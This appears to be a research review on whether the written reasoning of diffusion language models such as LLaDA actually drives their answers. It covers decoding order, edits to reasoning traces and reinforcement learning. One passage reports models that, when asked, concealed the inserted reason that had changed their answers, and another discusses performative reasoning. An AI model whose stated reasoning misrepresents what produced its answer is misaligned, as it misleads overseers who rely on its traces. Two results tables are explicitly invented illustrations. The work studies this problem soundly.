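A model may still need its trace even if the answer is predictable early, because "early" refers to the step count and much of the trace may already be in place. In one GSM8K problem that Li and colleagues plot, the correct answer became the top prediction and stayed there from step 119 without the cue and from step 88 with it. If the sampler revealed one token per step, as in their other GSM8K runs, 118 tokens were already visible without the cue and 87 with it.

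Their printed example has the same weakness. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, so 3 in total. Halfway through denoising, the answer 3 is in place while the calculation 2/2 = 1 is still masked, which they present as evidence that the model finds answers before completing its reasoning. But the model has skipped only one easy division. At that point the draft already states both facts needed for the answer, and "3 bolts" appears in the reasoning.

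The answer would have to be readable at the first step, when the response is blank, to show that the model needed none of the trace. Under block decoding without the cue, at most 7.9% of LLaDA's correct answers on GSM8K could meet this condition, because only 7.9% were readable at any time in the first quarter. With the cue, the limit is 59.7%. The first figure may be too low because the answer had no fixed position, and the second is high enough that LLaDA may have been able to answer many of the questions directly. GSM8K is also fairly easy for these models. Li and colleagues attribute Prophet's smaller savings on programming to answers that depend on earlier reasoning and so stay uncertain for longer.

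The trace can still affect the answer after a correct prediction at the first step, because the sampler usually discards that prediction and keeps a later one, which the trace can change. In Devasier's experiments, the verdict was predictable within a few steps but often changed when the justification did.

Early convergence can show only that the model didn't need the tokens revealed afterward to find its answer. If the answer settles on its final value at step 119, for example, the tokens revealed after that step might still have helped keep it from changing.

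Two studies disturbed the draft at different times during generation. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) tested 100 prompts and found that early disturbances changed the meaning of the output much more than late ones, which mainly changed the wording. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masked parts of the text again during generation and found that the period with the most influence on the outcome came after the beginning, though this result rests on three runs. Content may therefore take shape early but still change later, which fits Wang and colleagues' observation that answers appeared and disappeared.

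### Before and after reinforcement learning

Almost all of this evidence comes from the released versions of LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, to which the researchers added no reinforcement learning. d1 starts from this kind of model, and d1's training could have made the answer predictable earlier or later.

Wang and colleagues provide the only comparison before and after reinforcement learning, but they rewarded the property in question. They grouped the answers that the model predicted during denoising by meaning, computed the entropy over the groups, and used the negative of that entropy as the reward. If each step counts equally, a model that predicts 8 at all 64 steps has an entropy of 0, and one that predicts 8 at 48 steps and 9 at 16 has an entropy of 0.56. They trained a LLaDA model that had already been through d1's supervised training, using diffu-GRPO's likelihood estimate.

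Entropy fell after training, as expected, and responses became shorter. Accuracy also rose, although the reward didn't depend on whether answers were correct. On Countdown with 256 tokens, accuracy went from 19.9% to 53.5%, compared with 35.5% for d1's accuracy reward. But a model could earn the full reward by choosing an answer from the question alone at the first step and ignoring everything it wrote afterwards. The gain in accuracy shows that the model did something better than keep its first guesses, but not whether the answers became stable because the early reasoning improved or because they depended less on the reasoning.

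Li and colleagues' count would be a poor way to compare a model before and after training that rewards correct answers. It includes only responses that end correctly, so a model that learned to solve harder questions could appear to converge later even if it converged sooner on the questions it could already solve. A fair comparison would need to use the same questions both times.

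## Experiments that change the order of reasoning and answer

Logs of the denoising process show when an answer became predictable, but an experimenter can also control when the model has to write it. The simplest way is to prompt for the answer first and the reasoning below it. An autoregressive model must then choose its answer before writing any reasoning. A masked diffusion model can leave the answer masked, fill in the reasoning below, and then return to the answer. If written reasoning helps, putting the answer first should reduce the autoregressive model's accuracy more than the diffusion model's.

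### Asking for the answer first

*Thinking Out of Order* compares LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B in this way. The diffusion models had 256 positions, 256 steps and no division into blocks, so the sampler could fill any position at any time. On GSM8K, the reported accuracy gap between the two formats was 2% for LLaDA, 46% for Dream and 67% for Qwen. The paper calls LLaDA's stability "order robustness" and suggests that Dream is less robust because its developers adapted it from an autoregressive model.

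The paper also introduces ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems that separate finding numbers from calculating with them. In each problem, the model must find three or four values in about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text and use them to calculate the result of a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. In the answer-first format, the response gives the result, then the explanation, then the list of values, the reverse of how a person would work.

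| Model and rule for revealing tokens | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA, most confident token first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, widest gap between top two candidates first | 74.7% | 60.0% |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy first | 60.4% | 54.5% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

Qwen lost about two thirds of its accuracy, while LLaDA with its usual confidence rule lost 17%. (The paper's abstract puts LLaDA's largest loss at 14% and its conclusion at 4%, and neither figure fits this table.)

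### When the answers were filled in

According to the paper, hard answers come later because the confidence rule postpones whatever the model predicts with low confidence. The evidence comes from the four difficulty levels of ReasonOrderQA, all in the answer-first format. In the table, "values readable" is the step by which the model's predictions for the list of values were almost entirely correct.

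| Formula | Answer filled in, confidence rule | Answer filled in, left to right | Values readable | Accuracy, confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | Step 10 | Step 10 | Step 87 | Over 95% |
| X + Y − Z | Step 13 | Step 10 | Step 49 | About 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | Step 63 | Step 12 | Step 63 | About 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | Step 203 | Step 13 | Step 20 | About 1% |

The confidence rule delays answers at the hardest level by 193 steps relative to the easiest. But this delay can't explain most of LLaDA's correct answers. The two easiest levels make up 63% of the problems and, by a rough calculation from these accuracies, over 80% of the correct answers. At those levels the answer was in place by about step 10 or 13. The sampler reveals one token per step, so the draft then held about a dozen tokens, including the answer. LLaDA must have solved most of these problems from the passage,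 with little or no written reasoning.

On the hardest level, LLaDA did produce the answer after the rest of the text, but it got only one problem in 109 right. Answering last could therefore have helped mainly on the third level. Even there, the correct answers appeared at about step 30 on average, and the wrong ones tended to appear later.

*Thinking Out of Order* reports that the advantage weakens when the answer is about as easy to predict as the steps, and when the response is long. With X + Y − Z, the model is nearly as confident of the result as of the three values, so the rule has no basis for postponing the result, and accuracy stops improving after about step 20. In responses of 64 positions, the values were readable within 4 to 11 steps at every level and accuracy kept rising after that, whereas with 256 positions it levelled off sooner.

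The tendency for harder problems' answers to appear later may not extend to ordinary mathematics. On MATH-500, the paper found that answers to the hardest problems appeared only about 22 steps later than answers to the easiest. Yeom and colleagues, who left the answer at the end of the response, found that the share of answers LLaDA committed before the median reasoning token rose from 36.4% on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 92.2% on the hardest. Harder problems may delay the answer slightly and the reasoning by more.

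### What robustness to order can show

Qwen's answers to the same questions were much worse when it couldn't write the reasoning first, so writing it first helped, whether through the text or the extra computation. LLaDA's small loss of accuracy could mean that it wrote the reasoning first under both prompts and used it both times, or equally that its answers depended little on the reasoning under either prompt.

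The left-to-right row in the ReasonOrderQA table helps separate the effect of filling order from other differences between LLaDA and Qwen. LLaDA scored 47.2% when it had to fill in the answer before the reasoning, compared with 57.3% when it could fill in the answer later. Flexible order therefore added about 10 points, but even without it LLaDA scored well above Qwen's 29.4%. Part of this lead may come from the blank positions after the answer, which a left-to-right autoregressive model doesn't have and which may act as the latent tokens that He and colleagues describe.

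Unrestricted decoding may also have lost much of the benefit of reasoning under both prompts, which would make the order of reasoning and answer in the prompt irrelevant. The accuracy of LLaDA's predicted answers on GSM8K rose gradually to about 55%, along almost the same curve for both formats. Zhao and colleagues measured 76.7% for LLaDA at the same length with blocks of 32, and Yeom and colleagues measured 45.7% when they asked it for the answer alone. The prompts and test questions differ, but 55% is closer to the score without reasoning than to the score with reasoning in blocks.

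### Holding the answer back

A more direct experiment keeps the prompt the same and changes which positions the sampler may fill. Yeom and colleagues ran it on 247 GSM8K questions, using LLaDA with 512 positions. They tried free order, blocks of 32 positions, and a moving window in which the sampler may fill only positions within 16 of the leftmost blank.

| Instruction | Free order | Moving window | Blocks of 32 |
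|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| End with the answer | 77.7% | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 72.9% | 87.4% | 85.4% |

LLaDA wrote reasoning for almost every prompt of the second kind, so the step-by-step instruction mainly made the request explicit. The instruction lowered accuracy with free order, though the difference could be chance on so few questions. It also lowered free-order accuracy, from 76.9% to 74.3%, on the other 1,069 test questions, where Yeom and colleagues compared free order with the window. The share of responses that committed the answer before the reasoning rose from 15.9% to 24.5%, so asking for reasoning evidently doesn't ensure that the model uses it.

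The window helped most on questions where free decoding had committed the answer first. Under the plainer instruction, it corrected 59.5% of the errors on these questions and 16.4% of the other errors. This fits the idea that answers benefit from reasoning written before them, but the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. Accuracy also did not rise steadily as narrower windows pushed the answer later.

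To isolate the answer's timing, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple choice and reserved one position at the end for the answer letter. In one condition, they kept that position blank until step 140 of 281. In the comparison condition, they held back a single reasoning token that would otherwise have appeared at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
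|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

This is causal evidence that reasoning written before the answer can improve it. Delaying the answer changed Dream's choice on 24.7% of questions and LLaDA-8B's on 7.2%, and most of those changes were corrections. LLaDA-8B's choice rarely changed even though, without the delay, it had typically committed to a letter about 2% of the way through generation. One reason is that the wrong options came from other questions, so a model could often reject them as implausible without working out the answer.

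Fixing the answer's position also made the models answer much earlier than they normally do. Dream typically committed to its answer 42% of the way through generation on MATH-500, but within the first few steps when the position was fixed. These results may therefore not apply when a model can choose where to put its answer.

*HiLo-RD* (2026) examines what may trigger early answers when no slot is reserved for the answer. It studies 155 problems that a model got wrong with 512 positions and right with 1,024. In the shorter response, the model filled in part of the answer near the end while the reasoning before it was still incomplete. Just before that, the network's attention had concentrated on the end of the response. Adding 512 blank positions to the same draft weakened this concentration, and some answers became correct when the sampler had to delay them. Because the study includes only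 problems where the longer response succeeded, it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

*Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes 2,000 correct arithmetic solutions, hides the final answer and between 4 and 32 earlier digits, and has the network predict the answer in one pass. The error rate was 17.3 to 29.9 percentage points higher when the hidden digits were ones the network predicted with low confidence. This suggests that when a network answers early, a missing calculation matters mainly if the network can't already infer its result.

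### How an early digit misses a carry

The confidence rule would put reasoning first if the model were always unsure of an answer until it had the steps. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, show that a model can instead be confident too soon. They use long addition, where the right order of work is known. Take this sum:

54726 + 15275 = 70001

1. In the units column, 6 + 5 = 11, so write 1 and carry 1.
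2. In the tens column, 2 + 7 = 9, and the carry makes 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The hundreds (7 + 2) and the thousands (4 + 5) do the same.
4. In the leftmost column, 5 + 1 = 6, and the carry makes 7.

The first digit of the answer depends on the units column, four places away, because each column between them adds up to 9 and passes the carry along. A model that fills in the leftmost digit early adds 5 and 1 without the carry and writes 6. If it then fills in the other digits correctly, the result is 60001. Each digit looks reasonable in its own column, and a sampler that never changes revealed tokens can't correct the first one.

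The model's confidence is well founded. With random digits, only one column in ten adds up to 9, so three in a row do so once in a thousand cases. Checking just the three columns to the right is therefore nearly always enough to determine whether a carry is coming, but it fails on long runs of columns that add up to 9.

Kim and No trained a very small diffusion model on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers, using ordinary random masking, then tested the same network with two reveal orders. On sums with a chain of at least 28 nines, it got 99.2% right when it revealed the digit with the highest confidence first, and 100% when it started from the units. LLaDA-8B, without further training, got 91.5% and 100% with the same two orders on chains of exactly 28. In 15 of LLaDA's 17 failures, the wrong digits included the one just above the chain. The model gave those digits an average probability of 96%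 when about half the chain was still blank.

The network was the same in both orders, so the order caused the difference. At least for these sums, having the lower digits in place let the network get the higher digit right. LLaDA's errors peaked at 13% on chains of eight, rather than growing steadily with the length of the chain.

The same comparison gave mixed results elsewhere. In mazes with very long corridors, a better order raised the small model's accuracy from 93% to 100%. On nested list operations, working from the inside out made almost no difference. On Countdown, the confidence rule slightly outperformed completing one equation at a time, and in 9×9 Sudoku it beat the orders that Kim and No took from a solver. Confidence is a good guide only when what is already visible actually determines the cell that looks easy.

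### Training that follows the model's confidence

Kim and No also tested two training methods designed to match confidence-based decoding. PUMA trains on drafts that the confidence rule would produce, with the correct tokens filled in. PAPL keeps random masks but gives more weight to tokens that are already easy for the network to predict. The table shows accuracy on chains of at least 28 nines.

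| Training | Most confident digit first | Units first |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL, lighter weighting | 2.6% | 3.0% |

All three models solved at least 99.9% of ordinary sums, so a standard test would have missed the damage. PUMA's network could still add correctly when it filled in the units digit first, but training had made it fill in some digits too early. In 32.9% of the cases examined, it filled in the digit above the chain before any digit of the chain, compared with 0.2% for the model trained with random masking. All 751 of these early digits matched a guess based on that column alone, and 310 were wrong. PAPL had damaged the predictions themselves, so a better order didn't restore its accuracy.

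Methods that let the sampler revise tokens during generation, much as DiffusionGemma corrects its count of square numbers, raised PUMA's accuracy from 90.1% to at most 95.1%. Checking every digit of the finished sum, one at a time, raised it to 99.9% but required 33 extra passes of the network per round.

### Whether reinforcement learning could entrench the order

*Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning for diffusion models typically keeps a fixed confidence-based schedule during training. The rewarded samples are therefore generated in the same confidence-based order that failed on long carries. If a digit revealed too early is usually right, most of the responses containing it earn a reward, and the update makes the model more confident of it. The model would then reveal it even earlier in the next round of samples. This effect is an inference from Kim and No's results,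 because both of their methods imitate correct solutions without using a reward.

The risk should be greatest for methods that score tokens on the sampler's own drafts, since PUMA trains on similar drafts. But reinforcement learning, unlike PUMA, gives a negative advantage to a digit revealed too early if it makes the answer wrong. Methods that train the reveal order could even learn to reveal such digits later. The outcome probably depends on how often the shortcut fails on the training questions.

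d1's blocks offer only partial protection, because a single calculation can fit within 32 tokens, and there the sampler may still write the result before the numbers it depends on.

In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing how order affects training. They trained LLaDA with ordinary GRPO on samples written from left to right, scoring each token with all earlier text visible and all later text masked, so the update for the answer was always computed with the complete trace visible. At test time they returned to confidence-based decoding in blocks of 32 tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.6% to 89.1%. The same procedure with a fixed random order reached 82.2%, and their rerun of d1, with matching decoding and full fine-tuning, reached 83.8%.

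The comparison with random order shows that sampling order matters a lot, though random order also tends to produce broken text that rarely earns a reward. The comparison with d1 is less clear, because left-to-right training also replaces d1's rough likelihood estimate with an exact one. Ni and colleagues don't report whether answers came to depend more on the reasoning.

In these experiments, confidence-based sampling tended to skip words such as "Therefore" and "Since" and fill them in once the following text was in place. By then the model had little uncertainty about them, so the word joined two existing passages and no longer determined where the argument went. This greatly reduced the variety of solutions. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, at least one of 128 attempts succeeded for 83.0% of problems with left-to-right order, but for only 67.1% with confidence-based sampling in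 blocks of 32. With a single attempt, confidence-based sampling did better, at 40.5% to 34.5%. Larger blocks, which allow more freedom of order, gave less variety.

*Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) disputes the cause. When sampling is random, LLaDA's usual rule draws a token for each position and then keeps the most probable draws, so it discards most unlikely choices. Choosing each position before drawing its token removes this filter but still favors confident positions. That change closed most of the gap in solution variety between free order and left-to-right order. Some of the apparent harm from free order may therefore come from how the sampler picks tokens. However, the filter can't explain the carry errors, because Kim and No always used the most probable digit, which makes the two rules identical.

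## Experiments that alter the reasoning text

In the experiments on order, the model still wrote its own reasoning. Testing whether the content of that reasoning drives the answer requires changing the content while keeping the question the same. Researchers have often done this with autoregressive models, but only occasionally with diffusion models.

### The standard edits

| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
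|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and ask for the answer at once | The model didn't need the missing part | The missing part contributed, either through its content or through the extra computation |
| Insert a mistake | The model ignored the edited step or recovered from the mistake | If the new answer matches the mistake, the trace was load-bearing there. Any other answer may be a reaction to odd text |
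| Replace the reasoning with filler | The model could answer without meaningful reasoning | The model needed the content, or the filler disrupted it |
| Swap in another problem's trace | The question was enough | If the model gives the other problem's answer, it followed the text. Otherwise it may only be confused |

When experimenters insert a mistake into a reasoning trace or swap in a different trace, the new text implies a particular wrong answer, which they can write down in advance. Cutting the trace or replacing it with filler doesn't imply any particular answer, so these edits can show that something useful was removed but not that the answer follows the trace's content.

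A model that still answers correctly after an error is inserted into its reasoning trace may have ignored the trace or recovered from the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) separates these two explanations by keeping the error the same and varying what surrounds it. In one variant, the reasoning ends immediately after the error, so the model can't correct it in writing. In another, the model can't see the question when it answers, so a correct answer has to come from the trace containing the error.

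### Results from autoregressive models

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* that reasoning text can control an answer. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that almost always appears in the answer. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. The reason given was either mild (the "plausible" version), for example that pseudoscientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name, or hatred of humans (the "extreme" version). The table shows how often the item still appeared across 45,000 generations.

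| Model | No insertion | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The answers changed in the direction that the text implied, so these traces did affect the answers. But the inserted sentence is close to an instruction, and a list of great scientists has no correct answer that the model could work out from the question. The result therefore doesn't show that a model will follow a wrong calculation in its trace when it could do the calculation correctly itself. When Hao and colleagues asked the models why the item was missing, their replies gave the extreme reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases.

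In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) used problems that do have correct answers. They took responses in which Gemma-2-9B had reasoned in at least three steps and answered correctly, then changed one step that was a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They deleted everything after the change and let the model continue.

| Test | Accuracy without edits | Edited responses that carried the error to a wrong answer |
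|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The edits on GSM8K altered numbers or operators, while those on the other tests altered sentences. Jia and Mu therefore also tried sentence edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. The errors spread in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, compared with 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic. The task's difficulty for the model mattered far more than the kind of edit.

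The experiment does not fully support Jia and Mu's conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, because the model writes new steps after the edit and its answer may depend on those. If an experimenter changes the 40 in the flag problem to 45, a model might write "76 − 36 = 40" again and get the 8 from that step. It would have ignored the edited step but still used its reasoning. On hard tasks, the edit may not be what caused a wrong answer, because a model may give one on a second attempt even without an edit. Jia and Mu partly address this by showing that the responses with wrong answers reused more of the inserted wording.

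Other studies find that models usually recover from edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) applied seven kinds of edit at five points in the traces of nine reasoning models. Most models still reached the right answer nearly every time, though some of the disruptive edits made the reasoning more than three times as long. But all nine models had already solved the 600 mathematics problems used, and this selection favours problems that a model can easily solve again. Paraphrasing a trace without changing its meaning lowered accuracy, so a fall in accuracy after an edit can come partly from the new wording.

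Their edits did more harm early in the trace, whereas *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that errors near the end did much more damage than identical errors at the beginning. Both could be right, since an early edit removes more of the finished solution when the model has to continue from it, and a late error leaves less room for correction. A study that edits at only one point could therefore find strong or weak dependence because of where it edits.

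Much of the text near the end of a reasoning trace may have little effect on the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal states of nine open models to estimate when each had settled on the correct answer, across seven benchmarks. This estimate and the written text agreed on whether the model had reached the answer at only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal prediction had stopped changing while the written reasoning continued.

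Replacing the text of steps during which the prediction barely moved changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because it tests whether the text mattered. However, the experiment covered only those steps, so it doesn't show how much of a typical trace could be replaced with as little effect.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* altered the traces used in training rather than those written by a trained model. It trained small models from scratch on synthetic school mathematics problems, pairing each problem with its correct answer but with the reasoning for an unrelated problem. These models never produced a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar lengths.

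| Operations needed | Trained on correct traces | Trained on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 (all familiar problems) | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.4% |

The average of 82% comes mostly from short problems. The swapped-trace models solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. On problems longer than any seen in training, they did little better than always answering zero, which scores about 15%. They had learned to answer short problems directly from the question, but not long ones. This fits Jia and Mu's finding about difficulty. However, it shows only what a model can do when its traces are useless, and a model trained on good traces might still use them on short problems.

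Shuffling the words in part of each training trace did less harm. With 10% of each trace shuffled, the model's accuracy at 23 operations was 60.1%, slightly higher than when it was trained on correct traces, although none of the traces it generated passed the checker. Presumably enough of each training trace remained intact for the model to use.

### Repair can look like independence

An autoregressive model cannot erase a mistake inserted into its reasoning and can only respond to it in later text. Whether a diffusion model can replace the mistake depends on its sampler. *Finish First, Perfect Later* (2025) disputes the common claim that diffusion language models can inherently correct errors, because LLaDA and Dream keep every token they reveal. If an experimenter writes an incorrect 45 into a LLaDA draft, it therefore stays there, and LLaDA can recover only by putting better text around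 it or by working from the question.

A model that can revise tokens may instead change the 45 back to 40 and answer 8. The finished trace then looks unedited, and the edit seems to have had no effect, even if the model calculated the 8 from the restored 40. Aggarwal and colleagues give this as a reason why inserting mistakes is a poor test of diffusion models unless the experimenter also tracks how the drafts change.

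*Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) tests such repair in a model trained to correct itself. The researchers replaced between 5 and 50 tokens of ordinary web text with random ones, and a single denoising step restored 64% to 69% of them exactly. Random words stand out in a sentence, so a plausible wrong number in a reasoning trace might survive more often.

When a model repairs an edited trace, its answer can seem to depend less on the trace than it does. In an invented example, an experimenter changes 40 to 45 in 100 traces from a revisable model, and the answer is still 8 in 70 of them. The experimenter finds from the log that the model restored the 40 before settling the answer in 60 of those 70 cases. Of the 40 edits still in place when the model chose its answer, 30 led to 9.

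Even this 75% isn't a fair estimate, because the model may repair mistakes more often on problems it finds easy. The experimenter can avoid this bias by holding the 45 in place in all 100 cases. This makes the test artificial, because the model has to answer with a token in place that it would normally have removed. Running the test both ways would show how much of the model's apparent independence from the reasoning text comes from repair.

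The log also has to record which tokens were visible at each step. *TIPS* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) adds a small controller to LLaDA that can mask revealed tokens again. More than 90% of these re-masked tokens came back unchanged, typically after one to three passes of the network. A number in the draft can therefore be visible before and after the step at which the model predicts the answer, but masked at that step.

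### Choosing what to edit, and when

In an autoregressive model, the position of an edit in the text determines when it occurs during generation. In a diffusion model, the experimenter chooses the position and the denoising step separately. Changing position 60 at step 40 may affect the answer even if the same change at step 120 can't.

The simplest error would be to edit a LLaDA trace after the answer has appeared. The answer can't change, so the result would look like complete independence. The experimenter can avoid this in two ways:

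- Take the finished response, change the reasoning, mask the answer again and let the network predict it. This is easy to do with any response. But if the model originally wrote its answer first, the test supplies reasoning that wasn't there when it chose the answer.
- Go back to a saved draft from before the answer appeared, make the edit there and let generation continue. This tests the reasoning that was available during generation.

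With d1's block-by-block generation, the two methods are similar when the answer comes late in the text, because the model had already completed the earlier blocks when it predicted the answer.

The experimenter must also account for copies of the edited value. The flag trace contains 40 first as the result of a subtraction and then in "40/5". If the experimenter changes only the first 40, the second still leads to 8, and the subtraction looks irrelevant. With an autoregressive model, the usual remedy is to delete everything after the edit. In a diffusion model, text that depends on the edited number can also appear before it, because the sampler may have filled in that text later. The experimenter should use the sampling log to identify and mask every token revealed after the edited one, regardless of its position.

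Restarting from a saved draft without an edit reproduces the original response exactly if the sampler always takes the most probable token and reveals positions by a fixed rule. Any difference in an edited run must then come from the edit. To separate the effect of changing a step's meaning from the effect of changing its wording, the experimenter can add a control run that rewords the same step but keeps its meaning, such as replacing "the remainder is 40" with "40 stars are left".

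### Edits to diffusion models so far

No one seems to have published an experiment that edits the reasoning text of d1, or of any other masked diffusion model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, and measures how the answer changes. The closest tests use released models without further training.

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but only to train a controller of about 600,000 parameters that decides which positions are visible. LLaDA's weights stayed fixed. In one test, they replaced between one and eight visible tokens with random ones partway through denoising, and accuracy fell in every condition. Some responses recovered, while in others the errors spread to later text. The drop in accuracy shows that the drafts influence the answer, but not that the answer follows their meaning, because random tokens don't imply any particular answer.

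Another of their experiments changed the whole draft by running an ordinary confidence-based sampler, filling all 256 positions in any order, for the first 32 of 64 passes. The controller took over for the rest. Accuracy across GSM8K and MATH-500 was 31.3%, compared with 57.6% when the controller started from a blank response and had only 32 passes in total. The questions and the network were the same, so the inherited text made the answers much worse, even though the controller could have masked it. But the inherited drafts may have included answers as well as reasoning, and a wrong answer already in place could explain much of the drop in accuracy.

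The most direct test of reasoning text is Devasier's experiment on fact-checking, in which LLaDA predicted a verdict from flawed justifications. LLaDA's overall accuracy was 57.3%, but it judged only 17.2% of the true claims correctly, compared with 73.4% of the false ones. One true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence contained no dates, but the flawed justification put the confirmation in September, and LLaDA then rejected the claim.

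Flawed text thus changed "true" to "false" much more easily than the reverse. A test with only true claims would have suggested that the justification almost always decides the verdict, while a test with only false claims would have suggested that it seldom does. LLaDA may reject a claim whenever its support looks doubtful. Devasier compared the flawed justifications with ones written by people, but not with those LLaDA writes without a forced verdict, so part of the gap may reflect differences between human and machine writing.

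### Fixing the answer and refilling the reasoning

Diffusion models also allow the opposite test, in which the experimenter writes an answer into its position, masks the rest of the response and lets the model fill in the reasoning. An autoregressive model writes its reasoning before the answer, so the experimenter would have to mention the answer in the prompt.

In the flag problem, the experimenter could fix the answer at 9. If the model then writes "45/5 = 9" and changes an earlier sum to produce the 45, the answer has shaped the reasoning. If it writes "40/5 = 8" next to an answer of 9, the reasoning came from the question.

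Horvitz and colleagues took the 1,419 of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems that LLaDA had failed, put the correct answer to each in place, and had LLaDA write the reasoning again. One automatic judge rated 38% of the new traces as correct, and another rated 43% as correct. In one problem, a woman runs at 6 mph for 20 minutes and walks at 2 mph for 30 minutes. LLaDA had originally calculated that she walked 2 miles, for a total of 4. With the correct total of 3 already in place, it calculated that she walked 1 mile.

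Some of these traces might have been correct on a second attempt even without the answer, and Horvitz and colleagues don't report that comparison. Still, the example illustrates how supplying an answer can lead the model to correct its reasoning. The researchers also trained the base version of LLaDA on reasoning it had written around correct answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.2% to 66.1%, compared with 64.6% after training on solutions written by people. Reasoning written to fit a given answer can evidently be good enough to learn from, so the quality of a finished trace is a poor guide to whether the reasoning or the answer came first.

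A wrong answer makes the test stricter, because the model has to distort something to support it. Devasier forced wrong verdicts on LLaDA, which defended them in just over half of the cases. No one seems to have published an equivalent test for mathematics, where a program could check whether the calculations had changed to fit the wrong answer.

If the reasoning changes to fit a fixed answer, the network is able to fit reasoning to an answer, but it may not do so in normal use. The fixed answer is in the draft from the first step, whereas d1 decodes in blocks, so an answer near the end is not written until the earlier reasoning is complete. The test is more relevant to decoding without blocks, where Horvitz and colleagues observed LLaDA writing a wrong answer first and then a rationale for it.

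A positive result also doesn't rule out that the answer influences the reasoning. In Devasier's two tests of the same model, justifications and verdicts each changed to fit the other.

### A before-and-after experiment

To find out what reinforcement learning changes, researchers would have to make the same edits before and after it. Zhao and colleagues' four versions of LLaDA suit this well. Comparing the original with the diffu-GRPO version isolates reinforcement learning, and so does comparing the supervised version with the one that had both stages. The experiment could go as follows:

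1. Choose problems whose solutions contain an intermediate number that determines the answer, and compute the answer that a changed number would imply.
2. Give every version the same traces, with the same number changed, and have it refill the answer and everything that depended on that number. Use d1's blocks throughout.
3. Repeat this with each version's own traces, since a model may treat familiar wording differently.
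4. Run the unedited trace, a harmless rewording and a response with the reasoning left blank as comparisons.
5. Record whether the answer is correct, matches the edit or is wrong in some other way.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar design for autoregressive models. A separate model inserts errors into the first 100 tokens of a solution, and the tested model continues from its own text or from another model's. The paper reports recovery as a percentage of the model's success rate without the inserted errors, which makes models of different ability easier to compare.

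The following results are invented. They cover 200 problems that all three versions solve when the trace is intact.

| Outcome | Original LLaDA | After supervised training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the trace intact | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct after the edit | 80 | 76 | 130 |
| Answer implied by the edit | 104 | 110 | 56 |
| Another wrong answer | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Correct with the reasoning blank | 70 | 72 | 124 |

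In this example, the supervised model loses 62% of its correct answers after the edit, and the model with reinforcement learning loses only 35%. The share of answers that match the edit falls from 55% to 28% with reinforcement learning. A possible reason is that the model can answer 124 problems with no reasoning after this training, up from 72 (last row). These numbers would support the concern that diffu-GRPO strengthens the direct path from question to answer and makes the trace matter less.

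If the last row had stayed at 72, the same reduction in accuracy loss would more likely mean the model had become better at recovering from mistakes. To check, the experimenter could mask only the answer and change every copy of the number, so that the model has no room to write a correction.

This possibility is realistic. Jia and Mu found that inserted errors spread less in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an autoregressive reasoning model, than in the other two models they tested, and they attribute this to reinforcement learning. But they compared models from different families, and Li and colleagues point out that the DeepSeek models' training also included supervised training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

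Recovery from the error can be hard to distinguish from ignoring the trace, even when whole responses are available. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the responses that hadn't followed the error, and it classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of them as ignoring the error, depending on how they worded its instructions. Counting the answers that match the edit is much more reliable, because a program can do it.

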